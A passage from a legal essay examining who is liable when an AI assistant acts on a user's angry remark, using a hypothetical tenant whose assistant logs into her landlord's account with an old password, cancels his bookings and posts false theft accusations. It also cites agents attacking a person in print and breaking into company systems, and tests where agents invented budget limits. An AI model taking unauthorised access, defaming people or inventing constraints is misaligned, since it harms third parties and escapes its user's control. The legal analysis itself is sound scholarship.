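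Cheong and colleagues argue that the analogy fails at almost every point. Agency law assumes one principal instructing one agent, but the company that trained the model, the software developer and the user all shape what an AI assistant does. The assistant cannot reliably tell its principal from a stranger. It also misses instructions it should follow and obeys some it should refuse. Above all, an AI has no money, reputation or freedom, and the law relies on the threat of losing these to keep human agents loyal.

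Everyone in this dispute accepts that today's assistants are not legal agents, though they disagree about how much of the law is still useful. The objection about deterrence is strong against any scheme that relies on an AI's duties to make it behave, but it has little bearing on section 2.02, which can be used just to interpret Dana's words. A judge can ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood by those words without assuming that the software is loyal or fears being sued.

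The objection about multiple controllers does affect how to read Dana's words. Suppose the maker has given the assistant standing instructions to solve problems before the user asks. The assistant might then treat a complaint as a job because of the maker's words rather than Dana's. Actual authority has to rest on what the principal communicated, so a court that borrowed the rule would have to separate Dana's messages from everything else in the model's input. If the assistant would not have acted without the maker's instructions, that is a reason to consider whether the maker is at fault.

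### Yao's approach: finding where the assistant left the task

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts study the interaction log to find where the assistant departed from what its user had authorised. Yao takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action by the way people's plans fit together. Yao uses the comparison to show where the apparent cooperation broke down, without claiming that an AI truly shares a plan with anyone.

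Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In joint planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. Autonomous drift is when the assistant changes its goals or starts something new without checking with the user. A single incident can pass from one kind to another, so Yao would classify the harmful step by putting four questions to the log:

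1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool requests connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the assistant's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the assistant cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party?

If the step connects to the user's goal but the user never authorised it, Yao treats it as joint planning and compares the assistant to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor to achieve a result and leaves the methods to them is generally not liable for those methods. Yao's example is an assistant that was asked to get its user into the Davos economic forum and agreed to a sponsorship of about $31,000. In such cases, liability should tend to fall on the developer or the firm that deployed the assistant without suitable limits,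 although a user who knowingly gave it blanket powers might share the blame.

Yao compares an assistant that takes a step unconnected to the user's goal to an employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. An employer is not vicariously liable for a frolic. Yao argues that the user likewise should not be liable, and that the developer should be strictly liable for a defective design.

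The approach works reasonably well on the article about Shambaugh, one of the four cases Yao analyses, and is more precise than asking whether "the AI" or "the human" did it. The user set a lawful goal. The interaction moved towards drift when the assistant turned a rejection into a personal attack, and publishing the attack without a human check also raised a question about the software's design. For Yao, the user's own liability depends on how much freedom he knowingly gave the assistant and whether he ignored warning signs.

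Dana's case is harder because the dispute is about the first question. Her assistant's log might open with a goal such as "make the landlord pay", followed by a series of steps ending with the cancelled bookings. By Yao's test, this looks like joint planning with an unauthorised method. But the assistant may have written that goal itself by treating an outburst as an assignment. If the court decides that Dana set no goal, the same log would be evidence of drift from the first step. Yao's questions are useful once there is a task, but a court would still need the agency-law test, or something like it, to decide whether there was one.

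The comparison with a frolic is also doubtful. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope of employment by pursuing an independent course that is not meant to serve the employer at all. Dana's assistant was not pursuing a purpose of its own, and its log would probably show that it was trying to serve her. *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explicitly rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic. Cheong and colleagues point out that software lacks the personal motives that courts look for. Yao's result may still be sensible, but it needs support from product law.

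The contractor comparison also has a gap. It explains why the person who hired the contractor might not have to pay. The injured person would ordinarily sue the contractor instead, but here the contractor is a program. Yao puts the developer in its place, a policy choice that the contractor rule doesn't require.

Yao's framework also depends on the log. Yao acknowledges that the companies most likely to face a claim often control the log, and suggests that courts should hold missing or selective records against whoever was responsible for keeping them. Dana could be the one responsible for the records if she runs open-source software on her own computer. Yao also accepts that nobody has yet tested the framework against the decisions of real courts.

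### Dana's message, with one fact changed at a time

On the original facts, Dana probably gave no permission. She expressed anger about a man who had her money. A reasonable assistant might have offered to help her get it back, but could not have believed that she wanted it to make false accusations or use an old login against him. A court that treated the assistant purely as her instrument would skip this question and examine her own conduct, such as leaving the login active.

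Now suppose that a week earlier Dana had told the assistant to "handle" the landlord for her. This gives it a task and a good deal of discretion. It could write to him, turn down a poor offer and perhaps pay a small fee to file a claim, and Dana could not easily disown those steps. The assistant might then reasonably take her outburst as a request for a tougher approach. "Handle" still doesn't cover defamation. In Yao's terms, the accusations would be an unauthorised means to a real goal. Dana might share the blame if she had also switched off the assistant's requests for approval.

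Under section 3.09, actual authority ends, even if nobody cancels the instruction, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If the landlord had returned the deposit on Monday, an assistant that knew this could not treat "handle" as permission to act on Tuesday, even if Dana still sounded angry.

Next, suppose there was no such instruction, but Dana had complained in the same way about a courier and a restaurant. Each time, the assistant posted a harsh but truthful review in her name, and she saw it and didn't object. A reasonable assistant could infer from her silence that she welcomes a public complaint when she vents about a business, so a truthful post about the deposit might well be within its authority. False claims of theft would not be, because she had never accepted anything like them. If the earlier reviews had been lies and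 she had knowingly let them stand, the landlord's case would be far stronger.

How the assistant learned Dana's habits would matter. A note in its memory that Dana likes it to act when she is upset could be a fair summary of what she accepted, and so be based on something she communicated, or it could be only the assistant's own mistaken guess, saved as a fact.

Finally, suppose the assistant reports what it has done and Dana replies, "Good." If the report was vague, she did not know enough to ratify the act. If it fully described the false posts and the cancelled bookings, her reply is much more likely to count as ratification, although it is as ambiguous as her first message. She may be approving the act as her own, or she may only be pleased that something bad happened to a man she dislikes. What she does next would help show which she meant, especially whether she leaves the posts up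 or asks the assistant to take them down.

The timing of that "good" could matter even more. Suppose Dana sent it after the false posts but before the assistant touched the landlord's bookings. The assistant could then more reasonably believe that she wanted the accusations repeated, and her reply would count as advance permission to repeat them. One word of praise for the posts would still be weak authority for cancelling his bookings through an old login, which is a different kind of act.

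## Can the user have committed a crime or an intentional wrong?

Even if Dana gave her assistant no permission, a prosecutor could still ask whether she committed a crime, because guilt depends on what was in her mind. Permission depends instead on what a reasonable assistant would have understood from her words. A user can therefore be guilty even if her message sounded like a complaint, or innocent even if it sounded like an order.

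Most serious crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty mind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on for their criminal laws, ranks the guilty states of mind. A person acts purposely if she wants the result, knowingly if she is practically certain it will follow, and recklessly if she consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. She is negligent if she should have noticed the risk but didn't. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have known the facts that made her conduct criminal.

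Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they ask a jury to infer the defendant's state of mind from the circumstances. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which a man took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he believed the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had presumed criminal intent from the taking itself. Similarly, the cancelled bookings would not by themselves prove Dana's intent.

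The landlord could also sue Dana for an intentional wrong, most naturally deliberate interference with his guests' contracts with him. Tort law counts a result as intended if the defendant wanted it or knew with substantial certainty that it would follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down, and she fell and broke her hip. Washington's highest court held that he could be liable without wanting to hurt her, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. On the original facts, Dana did not know with substantial certainty that harm would follow. Even in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, assistants usually kept to their instructions.

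### Using the assistant as a tool

The law is simplest when a user plainly orders a crime. Just Security compares an AI's help to a human accomplice's, which doesn't reduce the guilt of the person who commits the crime. If Dana had written "Use his old password and cancel all his June bookings", a prosecutor could treat her as having done it herself, even if she didn't know how the assistant found the right page.

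A vaguer message makes the user's intent harder to prove. "Wreck his summer, you've got his password" names no particular act, but a jury could easily infer that she wanted the assistant to get into his account. "Someone should make this man pay" mentions neither an account nor a password, so to convict her, a jury would need other evidence that she meant it as an order and had something like the cancellations in mind.

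### Solicitation and the word "person"

Someone who asks another person to commit a crime can be guilty of solicitation even if the other person refuses. Section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code applies to someone who, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating a crime, "commands, encourages or requests another person to engage in specific conduct" that would be criminal.

Dana had no such purpose if she was only venting, as Henry II swore he had been, and her remark describes no specific conduct. But even an explicit order to an assistant might not be solicitation, because solicitation must be directed at "another person". The Code's definition of a person includes human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but does not mention software.

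Section 5.04 gives a prosecutor only a weak argument that asking an assistant to commit a crime is solicitation. Under that section, it doesn't matter that the person solicited is legally irresponsible or immune from prosecution, so asking a small child to steal can be solicitation. A prosecutor might argue that an assistant is at least as irresponsible as a small child, but the section still assumes that the defendant solicited a person.

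The difference matters most when the assistant refuses. If Dana asks a human hacker to break into the landlord's account and he declines, she has already committed solicitation in a state that follows the Code. If an assistant declines the same request, a prosecutor would probably have to charge her with an attempt, which requires a substantial step towards the crime. Under Section 5.01, "soliciting an innocent agent", for example, can count as such a step. This wording fits software better because it doesn't contain the word "person".

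### Acting through an innocent agent

An innocent agent is someone who carries out a crime without a guilty mind, at the urging of someone who has one. For example, a thief might tell a hotel porter that a stranger's suitcase is his own and ask him to load it into a taxi. The porter has committed no crime, and the law treats the thief as the person who took the suitcase.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent, because it acts with considerable independence but cannot have a guilty mind. The innocent-agent doctrine suits cases where a user deceives her assistant. Suppose Dana expects her assistant to refuse to break into an account, so she tells it that the landlord has asked her to cancel his bookings for him. Dana then has the guilty mind for an act that the assistant performs.

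The word "person" is a problem here too. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Code covers a defendant who, with the guilty mind that the offence requires, "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". Read literally, this does not cover causing a program to do it. But a prosecutor in a state that follows the Code could instead call the assistant a tool and charge Dana with committing the crime herself, so the wording is unlikely to protect a user who planned the harm. The federal equivalent is easier to apply because it punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if they did it directly, and it does not specify who or what must perform the act.

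The doctrine attributes the act to the person behind it, but she must already have the state of mind that the crime requires, so it cannot be used to convict a user who planned nothing. Dana was furious with the landlord but did not intend to get into his account, so on the original facts the doctrine does not make her guilty. A rival who deliberately used his own AI to persuade hers to do so would be in a different position.

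### Venting to an assistant that is known to act

Now suppose Dana knows that her assistant may act on her complaints. Last month she complained to it about a former flatmate, and it used a saved password to cancel his gym membership. She changed nothing, and last night she vented about the landlord.

This looks more like recklessness. Just Security describes *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case about two large, aggressive dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. Their owner, Marjorie Knoller, had kept walking them through the building unmuzzled despite repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. The state's Supreme Court held that the malice required for her murder charge meant awareness that her conduct endangered someone's life, and that she did not have to intend the death. One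 cancelled gym membership is far less warning than Knoller had, but it would make it hard for Dana to claim that the risk never occurred to her.

People have already pleaded guilty or no contest to crimes involving automated systems they were supposed to supervise. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been watching a streamed show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang also cite a Tesla driver in California who had Autopilot engaged and pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter in 2023. Neither crime requires an intent to hurt anyone.

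But Dana's assistant did not put anyone's life in danger, and recklessness is not enough for every crime. The main federal law against breaking into computers, for example, requires intentional access. Dana's awareness of the risk would matter more if it showed that she vented because she expected the assistant to act. Her remark would then be a disguised order, and she would have acted purposely.

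A person is wilfully blind if she avoids finding out the truth. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with marijuana in a hidden compartment, and said he hadn't known it was there. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which Gervais and Nay quote, a person knows a fact if she "is aware of a high probability" that it exists, unless she actually believes that it doesn't.

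Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a user who exploits a system she knows to be risky, in order to cause harm, could be wilfully blind to the foreseeable consequences. This stretches the doctrine, because section 2.02(7) covers existing facts, and what an assistant might do tomorrow is only a prediction. The doctrine would fit better once the assistant has started. Suppose it reports "making progress with the landlord's account", and Dana, who strongly suspects a break-in, replies, "Keep going, and don't tell me how." She could hardly claim in her defence that she didn't know. Her reply also encourages further access, whereas ignoring the report would not.

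### Who accessed the landlord's account?

The cancelled bookings are the part of the story most likely to interest a prosecutor, because unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime in itself. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which also allows civil claims. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information by doing so. The statute also punishes recklessly causing damage, but only where the access was intentional.

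On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered who accesses a website when an AI agent does the browsing. The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

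Amazon did not want Perplexity's assistant on its site and sued the company in November 2025. An earlier ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported its case. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform could withdraw another company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins with that company. In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order) against Perplexity.

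The appeals court overturned the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person or an organisation such as a company. It found that users were accessing Amazon through their own computers, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed it. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using AI agents.

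This reasoning could hurt Dana, because it suggests that she, rather than the maker of her assistant, accessed the landlord's account. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. But those users had directed the assistant to find things on Amazon, while Dana had not directed hers to go anywhere. The court also noted that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it relies on the user and on Perplexity's servers. An assistant that starts itself on a timer and chooses which sites to visit is harder to describe as its user's tool.

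The court did not decide what "intentionally" means when software performs the act. Judge John Hinderaker asked during the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on the investment site Stockopedia. The court decided the case on the question of access, so it didn't need to answer him. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* cites several law firms as saying that no court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion. The firms were commenting on incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

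The court limited its ruling to "access" under this statute and the evidence before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate users' access through its terms of service. The court ruled on who would probably win and sent the case back to the lower court. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the matter, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

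Dana's prosecutor would face another difficulty because the landlord had once shared the login. If he never withdrew it, her lawyer could argue that the access was authorised, even though the cancellations were spiteful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. *Power Ventures* would help the prosecutor only if the booking site itself had objected.

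The argument about persons and tools does not arise under British law. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to cause "a computer to perform any function" intending to gain access that one knows to be unauthorised. A user can cause a computer to perform a function by typing a message to an assistant. But she must also intend the access, so Dana's outburst would probably not be a crime under this section, just as it probably would not be under the American statute.

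### Two proposals for finding intent when a machine acted

Some scholars want courts to make more use of the machine's own behaviour. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never been a simple report on what someone was thinking, since courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They would let a court treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and assign responsibility to the people behind it. The court would weigh five factors:

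- how far the AI acted on its own initiative;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky or sensitive the setting is.

To study persistence, researchers had an AI agent build a small web server while they disrupted its work with missing components, refused permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

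By these measures, the cancellations look intentional. Dana's assistant found the booking site, tried a password and worked out how to cancel. But its persistence would show only that it was pursuing a goal, not that Dana had given it one. Gervais and Nay stated the agent's goal at the start of their experiment, whereas the dispute in Dana's case is whether there was a goal at all. Their use of opacity is also hard to accept in a criminal trial. If nobody can reconstruct why an assistant acted, that may be a good reason to make a company pay, but a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so missing evidence should favour the accused.

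Gervais and Nay accept much of this. They warn that stretching mens rea too far could damage the credibility of criminal law, and they would concentrate on people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems. They also discuss the objection that attributing intent to an AI amounts to making it a legal person. They answer that a human or a company would always be ultimately responsible. That is convincing, but it doesn't help a jury decide what Dana wanted.

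Mukherjee and Chang also start with the machine, but use it as evidence about each person who influenced it. They treat the goals built into a system as evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. A court would then draw a diagram with arrows between the people, companies and AIs involved, and weight each arrow by how much that link contributed to the harm.

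In their main example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI sends out other programs that copy protected material. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent. The developer's arrow is heavy if its tests had shown that the AI would do this and it failed to add reasonable safeguards. A user who tells the AI to bypass a competitor's access restrictions also gets a heavy arrow. Dana's outburst would probably get a light one, or a heavier one if she knew about the flatmate's gym membership.

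This is a useful way to organise a complicated case, but it can confuse what a machine predicted with what a person knew. Mukherjee and Chang would hold a developer responsible for knowing about warnings in its system's logs. That makes sense in a negligence claim, which depends on what a careful developer would have known. But if Dana's assistant logged a warning that the landlord might not consent, and she never saw it, the warning is no evidence that she intended the access. The weights don't resolve this either, because Mukherjee and Chang leave them to the judge or jury, who would have to decide what Dana knew before choosing a weight.

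### What Dana's records could show

A prosecutor would want the whole conversation, the assistant's settings and whatever Dana wrote after the cancellations. The table gives examples of evidence that could change the answer.

| Evidence | Suggests guilt | Suggests innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | She asked whether the landlord's old password still worked | She asked for help with a letter about her deposit |
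| Earlier outbursts | The assistant had acted on them, and she knew | It had only ever replied with sympathy |
| Settings | She turned off approval requests just before venting | She had never changed the settings |
| Reaction afterwards | She told it to hide what it had done | She tried to restore the bookings and warned the landlord |

How much the settings prove depends on when Dana changed them. If she turned off approval requests months ago because they were annoying, she may have been careless, but that is little evidence of what she intended toward the landlord. The case against her would be much stronger if the assistant had asked, "Shall I log in to his account?" and she had responded by switching off the requests and repeating that someone should make him pay. A jury could reasonably conclude that she wanted the assistant to log in without her having to say so.

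If she is delighted to learn afterwards that the bookings are gone, that doesn't make her guilty of cancelling them. Criminal law has no equivalent of ratification, because the guilty mind has to accompany the guilty act. Her delight may be evidence that she had wanted this all along, though people are often pleased by misfortunes they did nothing to cause. Deleting the log would look worse, and could be a separate offence if she did it to obstruct an investigation.

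Dana can also commit a new crime by how she responds to what the assistant has done. If it reports that it has used the landlord's login to cancel his June bookings, and she replies, "Now do July", she has clearly ordered it to cancel the July bookings. She might be guilty of those cancellations even if she is innocent of the earlier ones.

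## Can a user who never wanted the harm still have to pay for it?

Dana can owe the landlord money even if she gave her assistant no permission, committed no crime and was horrified by what it did. He would most likely accuse her of negligence, which requires only that she was careless. Some scholars would make users pay for harm done by their assistants even when they were careful.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that a claimant in an American negligence case must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury. The breach must be a factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that the link was close enough for it to be fair to make the defendant pay. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide whether there was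 a breach and whether it was a proximate cause.

### What Dana controls

Gabison and Xian describe two ways a person who delegates can be careless. Negligent selection is choosing an agent without reasonable checks. Negligent supervision is failing to take reasonable care in monitoring and controlling the agent, and how much monitoring is required depends on the context. Courts developed both ideas for human agents, but a court could reach much the same result by treating Dana as someone who was careless with a powerful tool.

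Dana could have been careless in what she let the assistant access. It could cancel bookings only because the old login was still there, just as Chris Boyd's assistant could spam his contacts only because he had given it access to his text messages. She may also have let it post and log in without asking her first, and she may not have been watching it. The man behind the article about Scott Shambaugh left his assistant running for six days after the article appeared, which would be hard to defend as reasonable supervision.

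A jury might also find it careless to type an angry sentence to a program that can act on it. But people complain all the time, and a rule against ever doing so around their own assistant would be hard to follow. The landlord would do better to focus on her assistant's settings.

The landlord may still fail at the duty stage, because courts rarely let a stranger recover purely financial losses in negligence, whether or not AI is involved. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. English courts take a similar approach. The landlord's cancelled bookings are the same kind of loss. If the assistant had instead used an old login to turn off the heating, and the pipes had frozen and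 burst, his claim would be much easier because his property would have been damaged.

The accusations of theft are different, because defamation law protects a person's reputation directly. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), American courts have generally required a private person who sues for defamation to prove at least negligence. Dana's carelessness could therefore make her liable for the accusations, even if she owes nothing for the bookings.

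### The price of a confirmation step

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The man who was supposed to be aboard had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

He concluded that the barge's owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. A precaution rarely removes a risk completely, so P is best understood as how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

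Here are some invented numbers for Dana. Her time is worth $25 an hour. If the assistant never asks before acting, there is a 2% chance each year that it will cost somebody $20,000. If it asks, the chance falls only to 0.5%, because she sometimes approves things without reading them. Asking avoids an expected loss of 1.5% × $20,000, or $300 a year. Suppose also that $12,000 of the landlord's loss came from the cancelled bookings, and that leaving old logins in place created a 1% chance of such a loss.

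| Precaution | Time in a year | Burden | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action (60 a day, 10 seconds each) | 61 hours | $1,520 | $300 | No |
| Approve only public posts and new logins (2 a week, 15 seconds each) | 26 minutes | $11 | $300 | Yes |
| Delete an old login she remembers | 1 minute | $0.42 | $120 | Yes |
| Search for every login she has forgotten | 4 hours | $100 | $120 | Only just |

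Dana does not have to approve everything, but on these figures she was careless not to require approval for public posts and new logins. The landlord chooses which missing precaution to complain about, so he would choose a cheap one. The result depends little on the guess about risk, because an $11 precaution is worth taking if it lowers the yearly chance of a $20,000 loss by more than about one in 1,800.

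The calculation should include more than the landlord's loss. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. A court assessing Dana's settings should likewise count everyone the assistant might foreseeably have harmed, which strengthens the case for the approval step. But it should consider only what she knew or should have known at the time, not the outcome.

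Nobody knows the real probability, and we can't estimate it from the published tests of assistants because the researchers built a temptation into every task. In practice, juries seldom multiply probability by severity. They compare the defendant with a reasonable person, considering how likely and how severe the harm was and what she could have done about it.

The missing step must also have made a difference. If Dana would have read and refused a request to approve posts calling the landlord a thief, the missing request helped cause his loss. If she approves everything unread, her lawyer might argue that the posts would have gone up anyway, but a court is unlikely to excuse her because she would have been careless at the next step too.

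### How precisely must she have foreseen the harm?

The landlord would argue that anyone can foresee that an assistant with free access to accounts might misuse one. Dana would reply that nobody could foresee that a complaint about a deposit would lead an assistant to find a forgotten password and cancel a summer's bookings. Abungu expects this disagreement over how to describe the events in every case about an autonomous agent, and if the court accepts Dana's narrower description, the claim may fail.

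In American courts, how specifically the harm must have been foreseeable depends on the stage of the analysis. When deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, courts in most states consider foreseeability, and most of those look closely at the particular injury or risk. A handful consider only whether conduct like the defendant's creates some general range of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage. When deciding whether the defendant breached a duty, most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable, as the drunk-driving examples show.

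Proximate cause is harder for the landlord to prove. The injury must have been "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", in the words of a Connecticut court that Abungu quotes. Even when some harm was foreseeable, a claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected. Dana's lawyer would emphasise the chain of events. The landlord's lawyer would answer that account misuse is exactly what people worry about when they give software their passwords.

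Some scholars think AI puts this whole approach in doubt. Abungu cites Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI will do if its own builders cannot. The legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch answer that only the general risk or category of harm should need to be foreseeable. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, by contrast, describes a "foreseeability gap" and proposes basing liability on why the AI failed, which would require developers to keep track of how they built the system.

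Abungu wants courts to judge duty by broad categories, so that developers could not escape liability at the outset by calling an accident unprecedented. Juries would still look at the particular facts when deciding breach and proximate cause. Abungu argues that developers choose to build powerful systems that are hard to interpret or predict, so it would be unfair to let them use that unpredictability as an excuse.

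This argument is good against a developer but much weaker against Dana, who did not choose how the model works. Abungu limits the proposal to developers and to personal injury. A version of it could still apply to a user who turned off the approval requests, because she would have given the assistant more room to act unexpectedly and could hardly argue that she isn't liable because she didn't expect what it did.

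News coverage also changes what counts as foreseeable. In 2024, a user could plausibly have said that she had never heard of an assistant interfering with a stranger's booking. That claim has been less plausible since the gym case made headlines in August 2026.

### The Legal Statement for England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker, one of the experts who supported the drafting, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Statement finds no conceptual obstacle to applying the law of negligence to AI. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

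Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes a stricter-sounding passage from the Taskforce, which thinks it "highly likely" that developers and "deployers" would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on the AI's capabilities and on "the degree of supervision that is exercised or should have been exercised". The phrase "acts of the kind in question" favours the landlord, because it does not require anyone to have predicted the particular act. It is less clear that Dana is a deployer, since the word better suits a business that uses an AI with its customers than a customer.

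The Taskforce starts from the ordinary but-for test of causation. Mishcon de Reya explains that the final version adds an alternative for cases in which several people's breaches contributed to one harm, but no single breach was necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose three former tenants' assistants all post false accusations, and any two sets of posts would have been enough to ruin the landlord's season. None of the tenants could be shown to have made the difference, but an English court might accept that each had "materially contributed to the damage".

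The Taskforce rules out vicarious liability for an AI's acts but recognises "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that uses an AI is likely to be liable if the AI harms a patient in a way the hospital had to guard against, even if it was not negligent in using the AI. Dana owes her landlord no such duty. Unless somebody was careless, the landlord would usually bear the loss, as Slaughter and May notes.

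His claim over the accusations may be no stronger. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's view that a person publishes an AI's defamatory statement if they "participated in, or authorised" its publication. A person is more likely to meet this test if they reviewed the text beforehand or deployed the AI to publish statements in the course of business. On the original facts, Dana did neither. The test awkwardly leaves a user who checks what her assistant writes more exposed to liability than one who never looks, although a claimant could still argue that never looking was negligent.

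The landlord's own conduct could reduce what he recovers. If he shared a login with a tenant and never changed the password, an English court could find him partly at fault for the cancellations. A 25% reduction would take $3,000 off the $12,000. The Taskforce notes that such a finding can never defeat the claim entirely.

### California bars one excuse

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not defend a civil claim by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was added by Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

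The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of companies. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm. But the bill says "used" without exempting consumers, so the provision applies to Dana too.

The bill limits defendants less than it may seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), written while the bill was before the state Senate, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. It cites Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. The claimant must still prove every element of the case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, stressed that it would not make a claimant's case any easier to prove.

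The bill's opponents, the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about how the AI behaved. They mentioned evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted text expressly preserves all three, along with any other affirmative defence. (The drafting is slightly odd, since causation and foreseeability are normally matters for the claimant to prove.)

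So in California Dana may not argue, "The assistant did it by itself, so I am not responsible." She may argue that a careful person would not have expected an assistant to use somebody else's login, that the approval step would have made no difference, or that the maker was more at fault. The distinction is fine, because all three of these arguments also rely on the assistant having acted in a way she did not choose. The statute prevents her from using the assistant's autonomy as a complete defense, but it does not make her liable if she was careful.

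### Should careful users pay as well?

Under the invented figures, a sensible approval step still left a 0.5% chance each year of a $20,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $100 a year. Under a negligence rule, strangers bear that loss, because Dana has done all the law requires. Under strict liability she bears it, and she might then decide that the assistant isn't worth having. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the same problem for users and AI companies: negligence may be an inadequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to others.

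The most familiar model is an employer's vicarious liability for employees. In a passage reposted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, Schneier defends a similar rule, under which the law would treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He argues that a company that would be liable for human writers' inaccurate summaries should also be liable for an AI's. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, calls it a fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents without principals. Li cites a related argument by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that AI agents have no intentions of their own, so responsibility belongs to the people or companies in the principal's position.

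These arguments convincingly support holding some person or company responsible, but they don't establish that it should be Dana rather than the maker, or that she should pay when she was careful. Schneier's examples, companies and a doctor, work for profit and can raise their prices to cover the cost of accidents. The rule for employers also applies to families, who can be liable for a nanny they employ. But a family can interview, instruct, supervise and dismiss the nanny, and an injured person can sue her too.

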